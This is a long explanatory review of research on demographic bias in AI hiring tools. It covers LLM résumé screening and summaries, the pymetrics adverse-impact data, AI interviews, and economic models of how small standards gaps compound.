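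The wording of the prompt affected how readily a model declared a tie. With the original prompt, Gemma 3 12B declared a tie in only 37% of the equal pairs of software engineers but picked the stronger candidate in 96% of the unequal pairs. After a person reworded the prompt, it declared a tie in 89% of the equal pairs and picked the stronger candidate in 69% of the unequal ones. A slight preference for a group can show only when the model chooses a candidate, so two auditors using different wordings could report quite different amounts of bias in the same model.

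Castleman and colleagues think that the training meant to reduce bias may have overcorrected it, and Gao and colleagues suspect the same. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) covered 29 models and 177 occupations. According to its title, alignment, the training that adapts a model to human preferences, increases the role of these characteristics.

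### Résumé summaries and unstable judgements

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) audited the kind of summary that some screeners write for recruiters. They built 1,073 résumés covering 232 job titles, using realistic job histories from an existing dataset and standard descriptions of duties from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They matched the résumés with real job postings and presented each one under eight names, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders.

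Four models (GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma) produced 982,656 summaries. Each was supposed to have three sentences reporting facts from the résumé and a fourth explaining how well the applicant's experience suited the job. The models were told to use neutral pronouns and to add no qualifications of their own. The researchers discarded summaries in the wrong format and incomplete sets, which left 928,568.

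On average, the names made almost no difference to the summaries. Depending on the model, summaries averaged 85 to 119 tokens (words or punctuation marks), and the largest difference between groups was 0.71 tokens. Average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, differed by no more than about 0.01. An automated fact-checker generally found support in the résumé for each summary's first three sentences whatever the name, although its confidence varied more for the third than for the first, especially with GPT-4o-mini.

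The names did affect the choice of words. Nghiem and colleagues measured how much the vocabulary of two summaries overlapped when only the name changed. Models can give slightly different answers to the same request, so they compared this with the overlap between two runs under the same name. The overlap was consistently a little lower when the name changed. The difference was largest in the third and fourth sentences and in the three open models.

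Variation in the fourth, evaluative sentence was concentrated in the tails of the distribution. Most résumés received much the same appraisal under every name, while a few received noticeably different ones. Those few would barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of summaries, particularly if some of the differences helped a group and others hurt it.

Nghiem and colleagues distinguish two forms of such changes. Suppose that replacing a White man's name with a Black woman's changes the decision for 40 of every 1,000 résumés. If she loses in 35 of those cases and gains in 5, the screener has a directional bias, and the selection rates differ by three percentage points. If she loses in 20 and gains in 20, which they call symmetric instability, the rates are equal even though the name changed just as many decisions. In a simulation where a language model made hiring judgements from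 the summaries, the differences in wording changed decisions, mostly in this symmetric way, so comparing selection rates would have revealed little of the problem.

Symmetric instability is unfair to the individuals it affects, but by itself it doesn't widen the gap between groups, because each group gains as often as it loses. That makes it weaker evidence for amplification than a slope difference would be. However, it is easy to mistake one for the other. If the 20 women who lost all had weak reputations and the 20 who gained all had little experience, the changes would be systematic, and they would produce a gap in any pool where one of those weaknesses was more common than the other.

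It is also unclear whether the variation is related to race or gender. Nghiem and colleagues measure noise by running the same name twice. This shows that names matter, but not that a White man's name and a Black woman's name produce more different summaries than two White men's names would. Their pool has 40 first names for each group, so this would be easy to test. If summaries for two names from the same group differed just as much, the variation would reflect individual names rather than race or gender.

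### Why removing names is not enough

Removing names before screening prevents the screener from reacting to them, and in the PNAS experiment it would have removed one of the cues that changed the models' pay recommendations. But the rest of the application can still contain clues to the applicant's group.

The Bocconi researchers tested this by deleting names, pronouns and other direct references to gender from the résumés their models had written. They then trained a separate program to guess from the remaining text whether each résumé had been written for a man or a woman. It was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Bot Mutiny cautions that this doesn't measure how accurately an employer could identify the gender of real applicants. Real résumés contain more individual detail than these did, and such detail made the models' résumés for men and women more alike.

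The program's success also doesn't prove that a screener infers the applicant's gender from the same clues. A screener might give lower scores to any man or woman whose résumé emphasizes helping colleagues. It would then be applying a single standard, and women would lose points because the writing software described them differently. Deleting the name wouldn't change this. The employer would have to change the text or the weight the screener gives to such descriptions.

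Castleman and colleagues found that explicit signals had more effect than names. When an award or a membership indicated race or gender, overrating was more common and most models were worse at recognising equal candidates than when only a name did. An employer who deletes only the name leaves these stronger signals in place. Deleting the awards as well would solve that problem but hide an achievement. The awards in the experiment were irrelevant by design, but an employer may want to know about a leadership award on a real résumé. Karvonen and Marks found bias from the names of colleges, which raises the same difficulty because few employers would want to ignore where an applicant studied.

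Employers also have to remove names before the first model reads an application, because removing them from its output is too late. Nghiem and colleagues collected summaries written by models that had seen the applicants' names, and the names had influenced the wording. Yet 99.6% of the summaries left out the first name, and none contained a surname or a gendered pronoun, so a recruiter who received them would think that the process was anonymous.

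## What do records of real applicants show?

An unusually large set of records on real applicants comes from pymetrics, a vendor that screens people with short online games. Bommasani and colleagues analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The pymetrics models are not LLMs, but their results include racial gaps that do not show up in a pooled average and that arose without different standards for different groups.

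### A gap that disappears in the total

Overall, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The impact ratio was therefore 0.90 for Black applicants and 0.91 for Asian applicants, both above the 0.8 threshold. Pymetrics researchers had earlier published a similar pooled analysis and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

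Because the four-fifths rule applies to each job separately, Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position with at least 30 applicants who reported their race. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if it failed the rule and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
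|---|---|---|
| Positions with an adverse impact on the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Recommendations lost compared with the most selected group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Asian applicants lost more recommendations in total than Black applicants because they sent about five times as many applications. The loss was 7.45% of all applications from Black applicants and 3.75% of those from Asian applicants. In the affected positions, pymetrics would have recommended another 29 of every 100 applications from Black applicants if it had recommended them at the most selected group's rate. Sex mattered much less. Only 17 positions had an adverse impact on women, and one on men.

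The researchers wrote a summary for general readers, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, which illustrates the effect of pooling with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ White rate |
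|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 500 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 1.20 |
| Finance | 500 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 | 0.70 |
| Both | 1,000 of 2,000 | 950 of 2,000 | 0.95 |

The finance position fails the four-fifths rule, but the pooled figure looks almost equal because differences in opposite directions cancel out. The warehouse model's preference for Black applicants doesn't help those who want to work in finance. The PNAS experiment found the same kind of cancellation between occupations for men and women.

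Calculating ratios position by position also distorts them. Each ratio compares a group with the group that did best in that position, and when there are few applicants, which group does best is partly a matter of luck. Even White applicants average only 0.96 by this method. Black applicants average 0.84, and some of the drop from the pooled 0.90 probably comes from this change of comparison. The count of affected positions is more reliable. Black applicants faced adverse impact in 136 positions before the correction for multiple tests and in 82 after it.

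The 10.62% of positions that failed the test received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications. These positions tend to be large because a gap is easier to confirm statistically when a position has many applicants. The test could easily have missed equally wide gaps in small positions.

About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics collected it. This is the biggest weakness in the data. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they have underestimated the total adverse impact, which seems right for the number of people affected. But the measured gaps between groups could be too large or too small, because applicants who report their race may perform differently in the games from those who don't.

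### One rule and unequal outcomes

Each position's model scored everyone's gameplay by the same rule. Two applicants for the same job who played identically got the same score whatever their race, so a correspondence audit would have found no difference. The standards gap within each position was therefore zero, and the composition gap accounted for the whole difference. The Malt study found nearly the reverse, with slightly different standards and almost equal averages.

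The fictitious applicants in the study by Kline and colleagues had equivalent résumés, yet the impact ratio for Black names was about 0.92, close to the 0.90 at pymetrics. Gaps of similar size can therefore have quite different causes, and hiding names could help only with the gap that Kline and colleagues found.

It is unknown why Black and Asian applicants did worse in some positions. One possible explanation, which the study doesn't test, is that the models learned from employees whom clients had picked as examples. If a client's earlier hiring had produced a mostly White workforce, and groups differed somewhat in how they played, the model could have repeated that pattern without any information about race.

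pymetrics says that it adjusts every model to avoid adverse impact, and outside researchers whom it funded confirmed that the seven models they inspected had this constraint during training. But a constraint that holds for the people in the training data need not hold for the people who later apply. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond when Fortune (2026) asked for comment on the findings.

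A composition gap would be easier to defend if the games predicted who would do the job well. Bommasani and colleagues could not check this, because they had no independent measure of applicants' ability or later performance. They also don't know whom the employers hired. They treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, but a recommendation only puts an applicant in the pool that a recruiter considers.

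The data don't support the conclusion in Stanford HAI's summary that such tools "increase racial bias", because the dataset doesn't show how these employers screened people before they used pymetrics. The paper mentions that Kline and colleagues found discrimination against Black names in 7% of positions, but this lower figure isn't comparable to the 10.62%. It covers only unequal treatment of equivalent applicants, whereas the 10.62% covers any large gap in outcomes, whatever the cause.

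### Rejected everywhere

Pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for every position the person applies to within 330 days of playing. Bommasani and colleagues therefore looked for systemic rejection, meaning rejection from every position a person applies to. It happened to 10% of the people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten.

Chance explains some of this. If every position independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average rate in the data, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four positions they applied to, and far fewer than 1% from all ten. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, and found more systemic rejection than chance would produce at every number of applications. The 4% figure is based on only the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, but more than 35,000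 applied to four.

In the extreme case, two employers used the same model, so rejection by one guaranteed rejection by the other. Companies shared 42 of the models in the dataset. But few people applied to more than one of the companies sharing a model, so most of the excess must come from separate models that gave similar weight to the same gameplay.

As a comparison, the researchers reanalysed the data from Kline and colleagues. They treated applications with the same name and the same other test characteristics as coming from one person. These fictitious people heard from no employer about as often as chance predicts:

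| Number of applications | No contact, predicted by chance | No contact, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |

Bommasani and colleagues infer that the excess may be distinctive of centralised screening by one vendor, but this comparison alone would be weak evidence for that.

Kline and colleagues made their fictitious applicants about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to favour the same ones. Real applicants differ much more, and recruiters who never consult one another may still turn down the same weak candidates. A fair test would track how separate human recruiters screen the same real people.

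The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, including models for jobs they had never applied to. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But when the simulation limited people to positions linked to their original choices by shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

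The published results don't break systemic rejection down by race, so they are evidence of inequality between individuals but not yet between groups. How much systemic rejection matters for groups depends on how rejections accumulate over a job search.

### Language models on real résumés

Studies of LLMs on real applications are much smaller. One comes from Eightfold, which has a commercial interest in the result because the study compares general-purpose LLMs with the company's own hiring model, Match Score. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used about 10,000 pairs of a real candidate and a job from 2023 and 2024. Software removed names, locations and other personal details. Nine LLMs and Match Score then rated each candidate's fit for the job, and anyone at or above a model's median score counted as selected by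 that model.

Match Score did better than the LLMs on both accuracy and equality. Given one candidate who had succeeded (by reaching an on-site interview, an offer or a hire) and one who had not, it ranked the successful one higher 85% of the time, compared with 74% to 77% for the LLMs. Its lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957. The LLMs' lowest ratios ranged from 0.640 to 0.809, with eight of the nine below the 0.8 threshold. All nine met that threshold for sex.

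The rates for individual groups give a less simple picture:

| Share selected | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Match Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 76.6% | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| White | 68.5% | 56.9% | 66.4% |
| Hispanic | 71.7% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| Black | 65.9% | 53.7% | 66.3% |
| Native American | 59.3% | 46.2% | 66.9% |

Both LLMs selected Asian candidates most often and Native American candidates least often, and the headline ratios compare those two groups. Black candidates' selection rate was 96% of White candidates' with GPT-4o and 94% with Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4o's failing ratio of 0.774 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.70 to 0.85.

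The models never saw a name, so these gaps must come from the rest of the résumé. If the remaining text gave no clue to race, the gaps are composition gaps, like those at pymetrics. But colleges and past employers may have given some clues to race.

The accuracy result also needs caution because the candidates came from Eightfold's own audit data. If recruiters saw Match Score before they decided whom to interview, the score helped produce the outcomes it then predicted. The LLMs had no such advantage and no training on hiring records. Still, the study shows that two screeners can produce very different gaps from the same applications, so a composition gap depends on the screener's weights as well as on the applicants.

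*Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's ratings with human ratings, which Anzenberg and colleagues did not have. GPT-4 Turbo rated 736 unaltered résumés that people had submitted for 20 openings in project management, accounting, sales and engineering. It scored work experience, skills, education and certifications separately, from 1 to 5. Four students rated each résumé on the same scales. Using students weakens the comparison with recruiters, although their ratings agreed closely with those of three industry experts on a sample of 60 résumés.

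GPT-4 and the students often disagreed. The correlation between their ratings was 0.57 for work experience and between 0.34 and 0.41 for the other three scales. Some of the disagreement arose because they scored by different rules. When a job required no certifications and the applicant had none, the students gave a 3 for meeting the requirement, while GPT-4 gave a 1.

The researchers then measured gaps between groups in standard deviations, comparing four racial or ethnic groups with White applicants and men with women. GPT-4's gap was larger in 11 of the 20 comparisons and the students' in nine. Only three of the differences were clear enough for the 95% intervals not to overlap:

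| Comparison | GPT-4's gap | Students' gap |
|---|---|---|
| Asian and White, work experience | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Asian and White, certifications | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Men and women, certifications | 0.38 | 0.03 |

Vaishampayan and colleagues conclude that the LLM's group differences were no larger than the humans'. That is fair overall, but the LLM's gap between men and women on certifications was larger. GPT-4's heavier penalty for missing certificates might explain this. If one sex listed fewer certificates, the penalty would widen the gap even if it applied equally to everyone. Men and women also applied for different jobs, which could also explain the gap.

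The published gaps have no plus or minus signs, so they don't show which group scored higher. GPT-4 and the students could have favoured opposite groups by similar amounts. The study also has no record of who got the jobs, so it can't establish whose ratings were better. Castleman and colleagues describe this as a general problem, because researchers rarely have a large set of real résumés whose correct ranking they know.

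### AI interviews and who gets hired

Field experiments on AI interviews come closer to hiring decisions. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), more than 3,000 people applied for real US jobs as programmers, web designers and content creators. Most were invited to record answers to five set questions, with no interviewer present. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored the same 1,019 completed interviews. The tool analyses transcripts with RoBERTa, an older kind of language model that doesn't generate text, and bases its scores on expert ratings of more than 125,000 earlier interviews. It therefore differs from a chatbot prompted to screen applicants.

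This is the direct comparison with human screening that most model audits lack. The minority row covers mainly Black and Hispanic applicants.

| | Everyone scored | Recruiters' top quarter | AI tool's top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 62.9% | 48.1% |
| Underrepresented minorities | 32% | 30.3% | 37.4% |

Replacing the recruiters with the tool would have reversed the gaps and made the gender gap larger. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.85 for women under the recruiters and about 0.64 for men under the tool. Whether the tool's gap is unfair to men depends on whose scores were more accurate, and equal shares wouldn't show that the selection was fair either.

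Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.2 percentage point higher chance of having a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. When both scores were in the same regression, the recruiters' score added almost nothing. The AI score explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job. The new jobs could be with any employer, so the result is about success in the wider market, not whom this employer hired.

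Only 40% of applicants invited to record an interview completed it, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely to do so than men. In a control group with no interview, 85% of applicants confirmed that they were still interested. Telling applicants that an AI rather than a human would assess them made no significant difference to completion. An employer that adopted both the recorded interview and the tool could therefore lose a larger share of women than men before scoring, then favour women in the scoring.

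LLMs can also conduct the interview. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the researchers work. An LLM interviewed candidates for junior technical jobs and rated their skills. In the first experiment, recruiters chose a shortlist from candidates who had all completed the interview, but only some recruiters saw the LLM's report. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had seen it then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. Of those shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it.

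The second experiment added the LLM interview to an ordinary hiring process with 34,493 applicants. The improvement was similar, at 20 percentage points, but the standard error was 11.8 points, so chance could explain it. About 75% of the people invited to the LLM interview didn't complete it. Both experiments measured success by the final interview, and their main results concern the quality of the shortlist, not gaps between groups.

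One experiment, reported in Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), did record who was hired. It covered about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants got a human interviewer, an AI voice agent built on an LLM, or a choice between the two. The direct comparison between human and AI interviewers included 53,660 applicants, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment research. After an AI interview, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70% after a human one. Those interviewed by AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. A 2026 revision of the paper adds that the productivity of those hired did not fall. After the experiment, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm that had hosted it.

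Human recruiters made all those hiring decisions. The AI changed what they learned about applicants but didn't score or reject anyone, so the experiment can't show the effect of an LLM's evaluation standard. The headline results also combine all applicants, so they don't show whether men and women shared equally in the additional offers. The closest evidence is a survey in which 3.30% of applicants with an AI interviewer reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those with a human interviewer. The survey measures how applicants felt about their own interviews, and they can't know how a recruiter treated everyone else.

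## How could small differences in standards grow into larger inequality?

The slope differences in the Malt study were mostly hundredths of a point, so they would matter much more if they grew. They could grow because applicants pass through several stages, apply to many employers and use each job to get the next one, and because what employers reward influences what people study. Researchers have measured unequal penalties in language models, as well as a tendency to form new preferences between groups from past decisions. Evidence for the other parts of this process comes from arithmetic, economic theory and studies of people.

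### Several stages in a row

Suppose a hiring process has four stages, such as a ranking, a screening score, a recorded interview and a final interview, and half of the men who reach each stage pass it. If women pass each stage at 0.95 times the men's rate, 1,000 male applicants end up with about 63 offers and 1,000 female applicants with about 51. Women's pass rate for the whole process is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, times the men's, although each stage looks nearly equal. A fifth stage with the same gap would lower the ratio to 0.77, below the four-fifths threshold.

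The gap multiplies like this only if every stage adds a new penalty. If the later stages just reuse the first score with the same cutoff, everyone who passed once passes again and the ratio stays at 0.95. The penalties also have to fall on the same group. With two stages at 0.95 and two at 1.05, the final ratio is 0.995. In the US experiment with recorded interviews, men were more likely to complete the interview, but the AI tool gave women higher scores.

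A later stage can also undo an earlier penalty. Suppose a screener passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 equally good women, and the five women wrongly rejected were the weakest of those who should have passed. If interviewers then pick the best 20 men and the best 20 women, the penalty has no effect on who gets hired. The penalty does more harm if it excludes people the interviewers would have picked. Among the Malt profiles, the gap between Arab and European men was largest for an experienced developer who was new to the platform, and a client might well have wanted that person.

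Strong competition for places can also magnify a difference. In their survey *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, Fang and Moro (2010) describe a model by Cornell and Welch in which employers have less information about one group. Employers' estimates for that group stay closer to the average, so fewer of its members get very high scores. Suppose two groups have the same average score, but standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.9. The less variable group passes at 0.84 times the other's rate if the cutoff is one point above the average, and at 0.58 times if it is two points above. Cornell and Welch proved that as the number of candidates per place increases, the chance that the group employers know more about takes every place approaches one.

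An LLM that gave one group less credit for every strength could produce this pattern. The evidence so far is against it, because the JobFair audit found no significant difference in spread between men and women for any of the ten models it tested.

Most audits of LLM screeners have measured a single stage of hiring. The main exception is the PNAS experiment, in which using a model to write résumés added bias before screening began.

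### Many applications, one model

People rarely apply for just one job. Suppose each application succeeds 10% of the time for group A and 9% of the time for group B. The table shows the chance of at least one success.

| Applications | Group A | Group B | B ÷ A | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| 10, decided independently | 65.1% | 61.1% | 0.94 | 4.1 |
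| 20, decided independently | 87.8% | 84.8% | 0.97 | 3.0 |
| 10, all decided alike by one model | 10.0% | 9.0% | 0.90 | 1.0 |

When decisions are independent, the relative gap narrows as people keep applying, because most eventually succeed. The gap in percentage points grows at first and peaks at about ten applications. Members of group B also need an average of 11.1 applications for a first success, instead of 10.

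The relative gap in failure rates grows with the number of applications. People in group B are only 1% more likely than people in group A to have no success after one application, but 25% more likely to have none after 20 (15.2% versus 12.2%). If employers treat a long job search as a bad sign, the people still searching will face a further penalty.

If one model makes the same decision about a person every time, applying again doesn't help, so the one-point gap between the groups and the relative gap both stay the same. But both groups do far worse. About 90% of applicants get nothing from ten applications, compared with 35% to 39% when employers decide independently.

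Using one model also removes differences between employers in which groups they favour. Kline and colleagues found that some US firms favoured men and others favoured women, so an applicant at a disadvantage at one firm might have an advantage at another. If all of these firms used the same screener, it would favour the same group at every firm.

Real screening falls between the extremes in the table. Applicants to pymetrics positions were rejected from every position they applied to more often than chance predicts, but far less often than if a single model had made every decision. The market is concentrated, and Bommasani and colleagues note that over 60% of the Fortune 100 used the vendor HireVue as of May 2023. But a vendor can build a different model for each client, and people in the pymetrics data submitted an average of only 1.24 applications to positions that pymetrics screened.

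Nobody seems to have measured how often different employers using LLM screeners reject the same real people. Two employers that use the same LLM will probably write different prompts and receive different pools of applicants. Prompt wording and résumé order both affect a model's choices, so the employers' decisions should be less alike than if they shared a pymetrics model.

### The first job

A harsher penalty for having no track record can keep people from building one. Gemini deducted slightly more from Arab men than from European men for having no projects on Malt. If Arab men lose some first projects as a result, they will have fewer reviews when they apply for later ones.

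In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) tested how much a first job matters by hiring 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and giving them either detailed or coarse public evaluations. Getting hired substantially improved the workers' later employment, as did receiving a more detailed evaluation. Because the selection was random, differences in ability can't explain the improvement.

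Her explanation is that hiring an inexperienced worker reveals how good that worker is. If the information is public, the worker benefits from it, but the firm that took the risk doesn't. Firms therefore hire too few newcomers unless newcomers can compensate them. Newcomers could do that by charging less, but Gemini took off about half a point when a freelancer asked for €100 a day less than the client's target. A newcomer who offered a low price to make up for a missing reputation would therefore have lost points for both.

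An invented example shows how much a harsher penalty for inexperience could matter. Suppose freelancers bid for one project a month, and those with at least one past project win 20% of the time. Newcomers from group A win 10% of the time and newcomers from group B win 9%. After a year, 72% of the newcomers from group A and 68% of those from group B have won a first project.

Suppose the platform then starts treating all newcomers alike. Group B still wins about 2% fewer projects in the following month, because fewer of its members have a track record. The gap now comes from the groups' composition rather than from different standards, so a correspondence audit would no longer detect it.

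This inherited gap is much smaller than the original 10% difference between newcomers, and it shrinks as the remaining newcomers find work. It lasts longer if people give up. If everyone who went six months without a project left for good, the platform would lose 53% of group A and 57% of group B. The gap could also grow if group B faced another harsher penalty at the next step, such as earning a badge, because the two penalties would multiply.

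Hoffmann and colleagues measured the harsher penalty in an LLM's scores, and Pallais measured the value of a first job among human employers, but no experiment has shown how many first jobs a group loses because of an LLM's penalty. On Malt's scale, where a score of 2.5 means a 25% chance of hire, the extra penalty for Arab men corresponds to about a 0.7 percentage point lower chance of hire, a little less than the difference in the example.

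### Lower rewards, less training

Standards can also affect what people do before they apply. Lundberg and Startz (1983), in *Private Discrimination and Social Intervention in Competitive Labor Markets*, modelled this for human employers. In Fang and Moro's version of the model, a worker's productivity is

q = a + bX

where a is the ability the worker starts with, X is the amount of training and b is how much each unit of training adds. The cost of training is cX²/2, so each unit costs more than the one before.

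Employers can't observe productivity directly. They see a noisy signal of it, such as a test result, and pay each worker their best estimate. That estimate is a weighted average of the worker's own signal and the average for the worker's group. The weight on the worker's own signal is

w = σ² / (σ² + σₑ²)

where σ² is the variance of ability and σₑ² is the variance of the noise. The noisier the signal, the less a worker's own result counts.

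A unit of training therefore raises expected pay by only wb. Workers keep training until the next unit would cost more than that, which happens at

X = wb/c

Let b, c and σ² all equal 1. If the variance of the noise is 0.25 for one group and 1 for the other, the weights are 0.8 and 0.5. The first group acquires 0.8 units of training and the second acquires 0.5. The two groups started with the same ability, but the second is less productive and earns less on average. An employer who compared the groups would find a real difference in productivity, even though the noisier signal caused it.

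An LLM could have a similar effect without any noise if it gave one group fewer points for the same training. Suppose a unit of training earns a man 1 point and a woman 0.9, and everyone has one unit. The gap in scores is 0.10. If people then adjust their training to the reward (with c = 1 and a point worth one unit of cost), men still get one unit but women get only 0.9. Women then earn 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 points from training, so the gap almost doubles, to 0.19. By the men's standard, 0.10 of this gap is a composition gap and 0.09 is a standards gap. The applications would show that women had less training, which would seem to justify their lower scores.

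People can respond to a difference in rewards only if they know about it or can sense it. The differences in the Malt study were too small for a freelancer deciding whether to take a course to notice. Many employers also reward training over many years, so a single screener's standard affects only a small part of the total reward. This mechanism would be important only if the difference were large, well known and common to many employers.

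### Standards that confirm themselves

In the Lundberg and Startz model, the groups differ from the start in how noisy their signals are. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) showed that inequality can persist even between identical groups, because employers' beliefs can be self-fulfilling.

In their model, employers choose whom to place in a better job, and only trained workers do it well. Employers can't see who has trained. They see a signal, and they place everyone whose signal reaches a standard s. If they believe that few members of a group have trained, they set a higher standard for that group. Workers know the standard and train if the benefit exceeds their own cost. The share who train is

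π = G(ω[Fᵤ(s) − F_q(s)])

Here ω is the value of the better job. Fᵤ(s) is the chance that an untrained worker falls short of the standard s, and F_q(s) is the same chance for a trained worker. The difference between them is how much training improves a worker's chance of meeting the standard. G gives the share of workers whose training costs no more than its benefit. A belief about the share of workers who train is self-confirming if the standard it leads to makes exactly that share train.

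Here is an invented example with a test that has three possible results:

| | Pass | Unclear | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained worker | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Untrained worker | 0% | 30% | 70% |

An employer loses twice as much by placing an untrained worker as it gains by placing a trained one. With these numbers, the employer benefits from accepting workers with an unclear result only if at least half of their group has trained. Workers' training costs are spread evenly from zero to the full value of the job.

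If employers accept unclear results, a trained worker always gets the better job and an untrained worker gets it 30% of the time. Training raises the chance of getting the job by 70 percentage points, so 70% of the group trains, and employers are right to accept unclear results. If employers require a pass, a trained worker gets the job 40% of the time and an untrained worker never does. Training then raises the chance by only 40 points, so 40% of the group trains, and employers are right to require a pass.

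Two identical groups can therefore end up far apart, with 79% of one group and 16% of the other in the better job. A very small difference in employers' initial beliefs can grow, but only if it puts the groups on opposite sides of the tipping point. If employers at first believe that 51% of one group and 49% of the other have trained, the shares move to 70% and 40%. If they start with beliefs of 60% and 55%, both groups end up at 70%.

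No single employer can end this by becoming less strict, because workers train without knowing which employer they will meet. A vendor whose screener served many employers might be able to, since changing its standard would change the reward for training across much of the market. A bad standard from that vendor would also do more harm than one from a single employer.

An LLM with fixed weights can't complete the loop by itself, because it doesn't revise its standard when applicants change. Somebody would have to give it the new results, for example by retraining it on recent hires or including past outcomes in the prompt. The theory shows that such a loop is possible, but no one has observed one between an LLM screener and real applicants.

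### Lenient standards can weaken incentives too

In Coate and Loury's model, a more lenient standard for the disadvantaged group sometimes makes it fall further behind. Workers have no reason to train if they will all get the better job whether or not they train, just as they have no reason to if none of them will get it.

In the example, suppose a rule requires employers to place both groups in the better job at the same rate, which is 79% for the advantaged group. If employers still think that few members of the other group have trained, they can reach 79% by accepting everyone in that group who passes or has an unclear result, plus four out of every seven who fail. An untrained member of the group then gets the job 70% of the time. Training raises the chance of getting the job by 30 percentage points, so 30% train, fewer than the 40% who trained under the strict standard. Both groups now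 hold the better job at the same rate, but employers are still correct that few members of the disadvantaged group have trained.

Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. In the example, it can exist only if the advantaged group makes up at least 81% of workers, because otherwise employers would comply by placing fewer people from both groups. The same rule can also lead to a good outcome, in which 70% of each group is trained and employers use one standard for both. Coate and Loury's rule of thumb is that the good outcome is assured if the signal is a weak indicator of who has trained, or if training would not be worthwhile for the average worker even under the best incentives.

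Laboratory evidence is more encouraging than the theory. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) had people play the game. It easily reproduced the good outcome but could not reproduce the patronising one, because participants invested more than the theory predicts. *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2018) induced discrimination between workers, then paid firms subsidies for hiring from the disadvantaged group. Subsidies of different sizes and durations had nearly the same effect.

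By this logic, Gemini's smaller penalty for Arab men and women who lacked experience could reduce their incentive to gain it. The effect would be tiny, because an Arab man without enough experience still lost about 2.2 points.

### Learning from past hires

All the mechanisms so far start with a difference in treatment, or at least in beliefs. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), from Princeton and the University of Chicago, tested whether LLMs would create a difference where there was none. They adapted a game that psychologists had already used with people.

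The model advises the mayor of a fictional city, where four invented groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki apply for jobs. In each of 40 rounds there is one vacancy and one applicant from each group. The model picks an applicant and is then told whether the hire succeeded. The goal is to make as many successful hires as possible. The jobs fall into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. The model isn't told that every applicant has the same 90% chance of success in every job.

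Suppose the model happens to hire a Tufa as a doctor and the hire succeeds. At the next vacancy for a doctor, Tufas have a perfect record and the other groups have none, so the model picks a Tufa again. That hire will probably succeed too. The model never gets evidence that a Weki would have done equally well, and Wekis may get stuck in whatever job they happened to get first.

Wu and colleagues measured this sorting with an index that is 0 if each group's jobs are spread evenly across the four types and 2 if each group gets only one type. They ran the game 30 times for each model and type of prompt.

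| Who assigned the jobs | Sorting index |
|---|---|
| Fair random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading LLMs | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

(Random assignment doesn't score exactly 0 because 40 rounds are too few for a perfectly even spread.)

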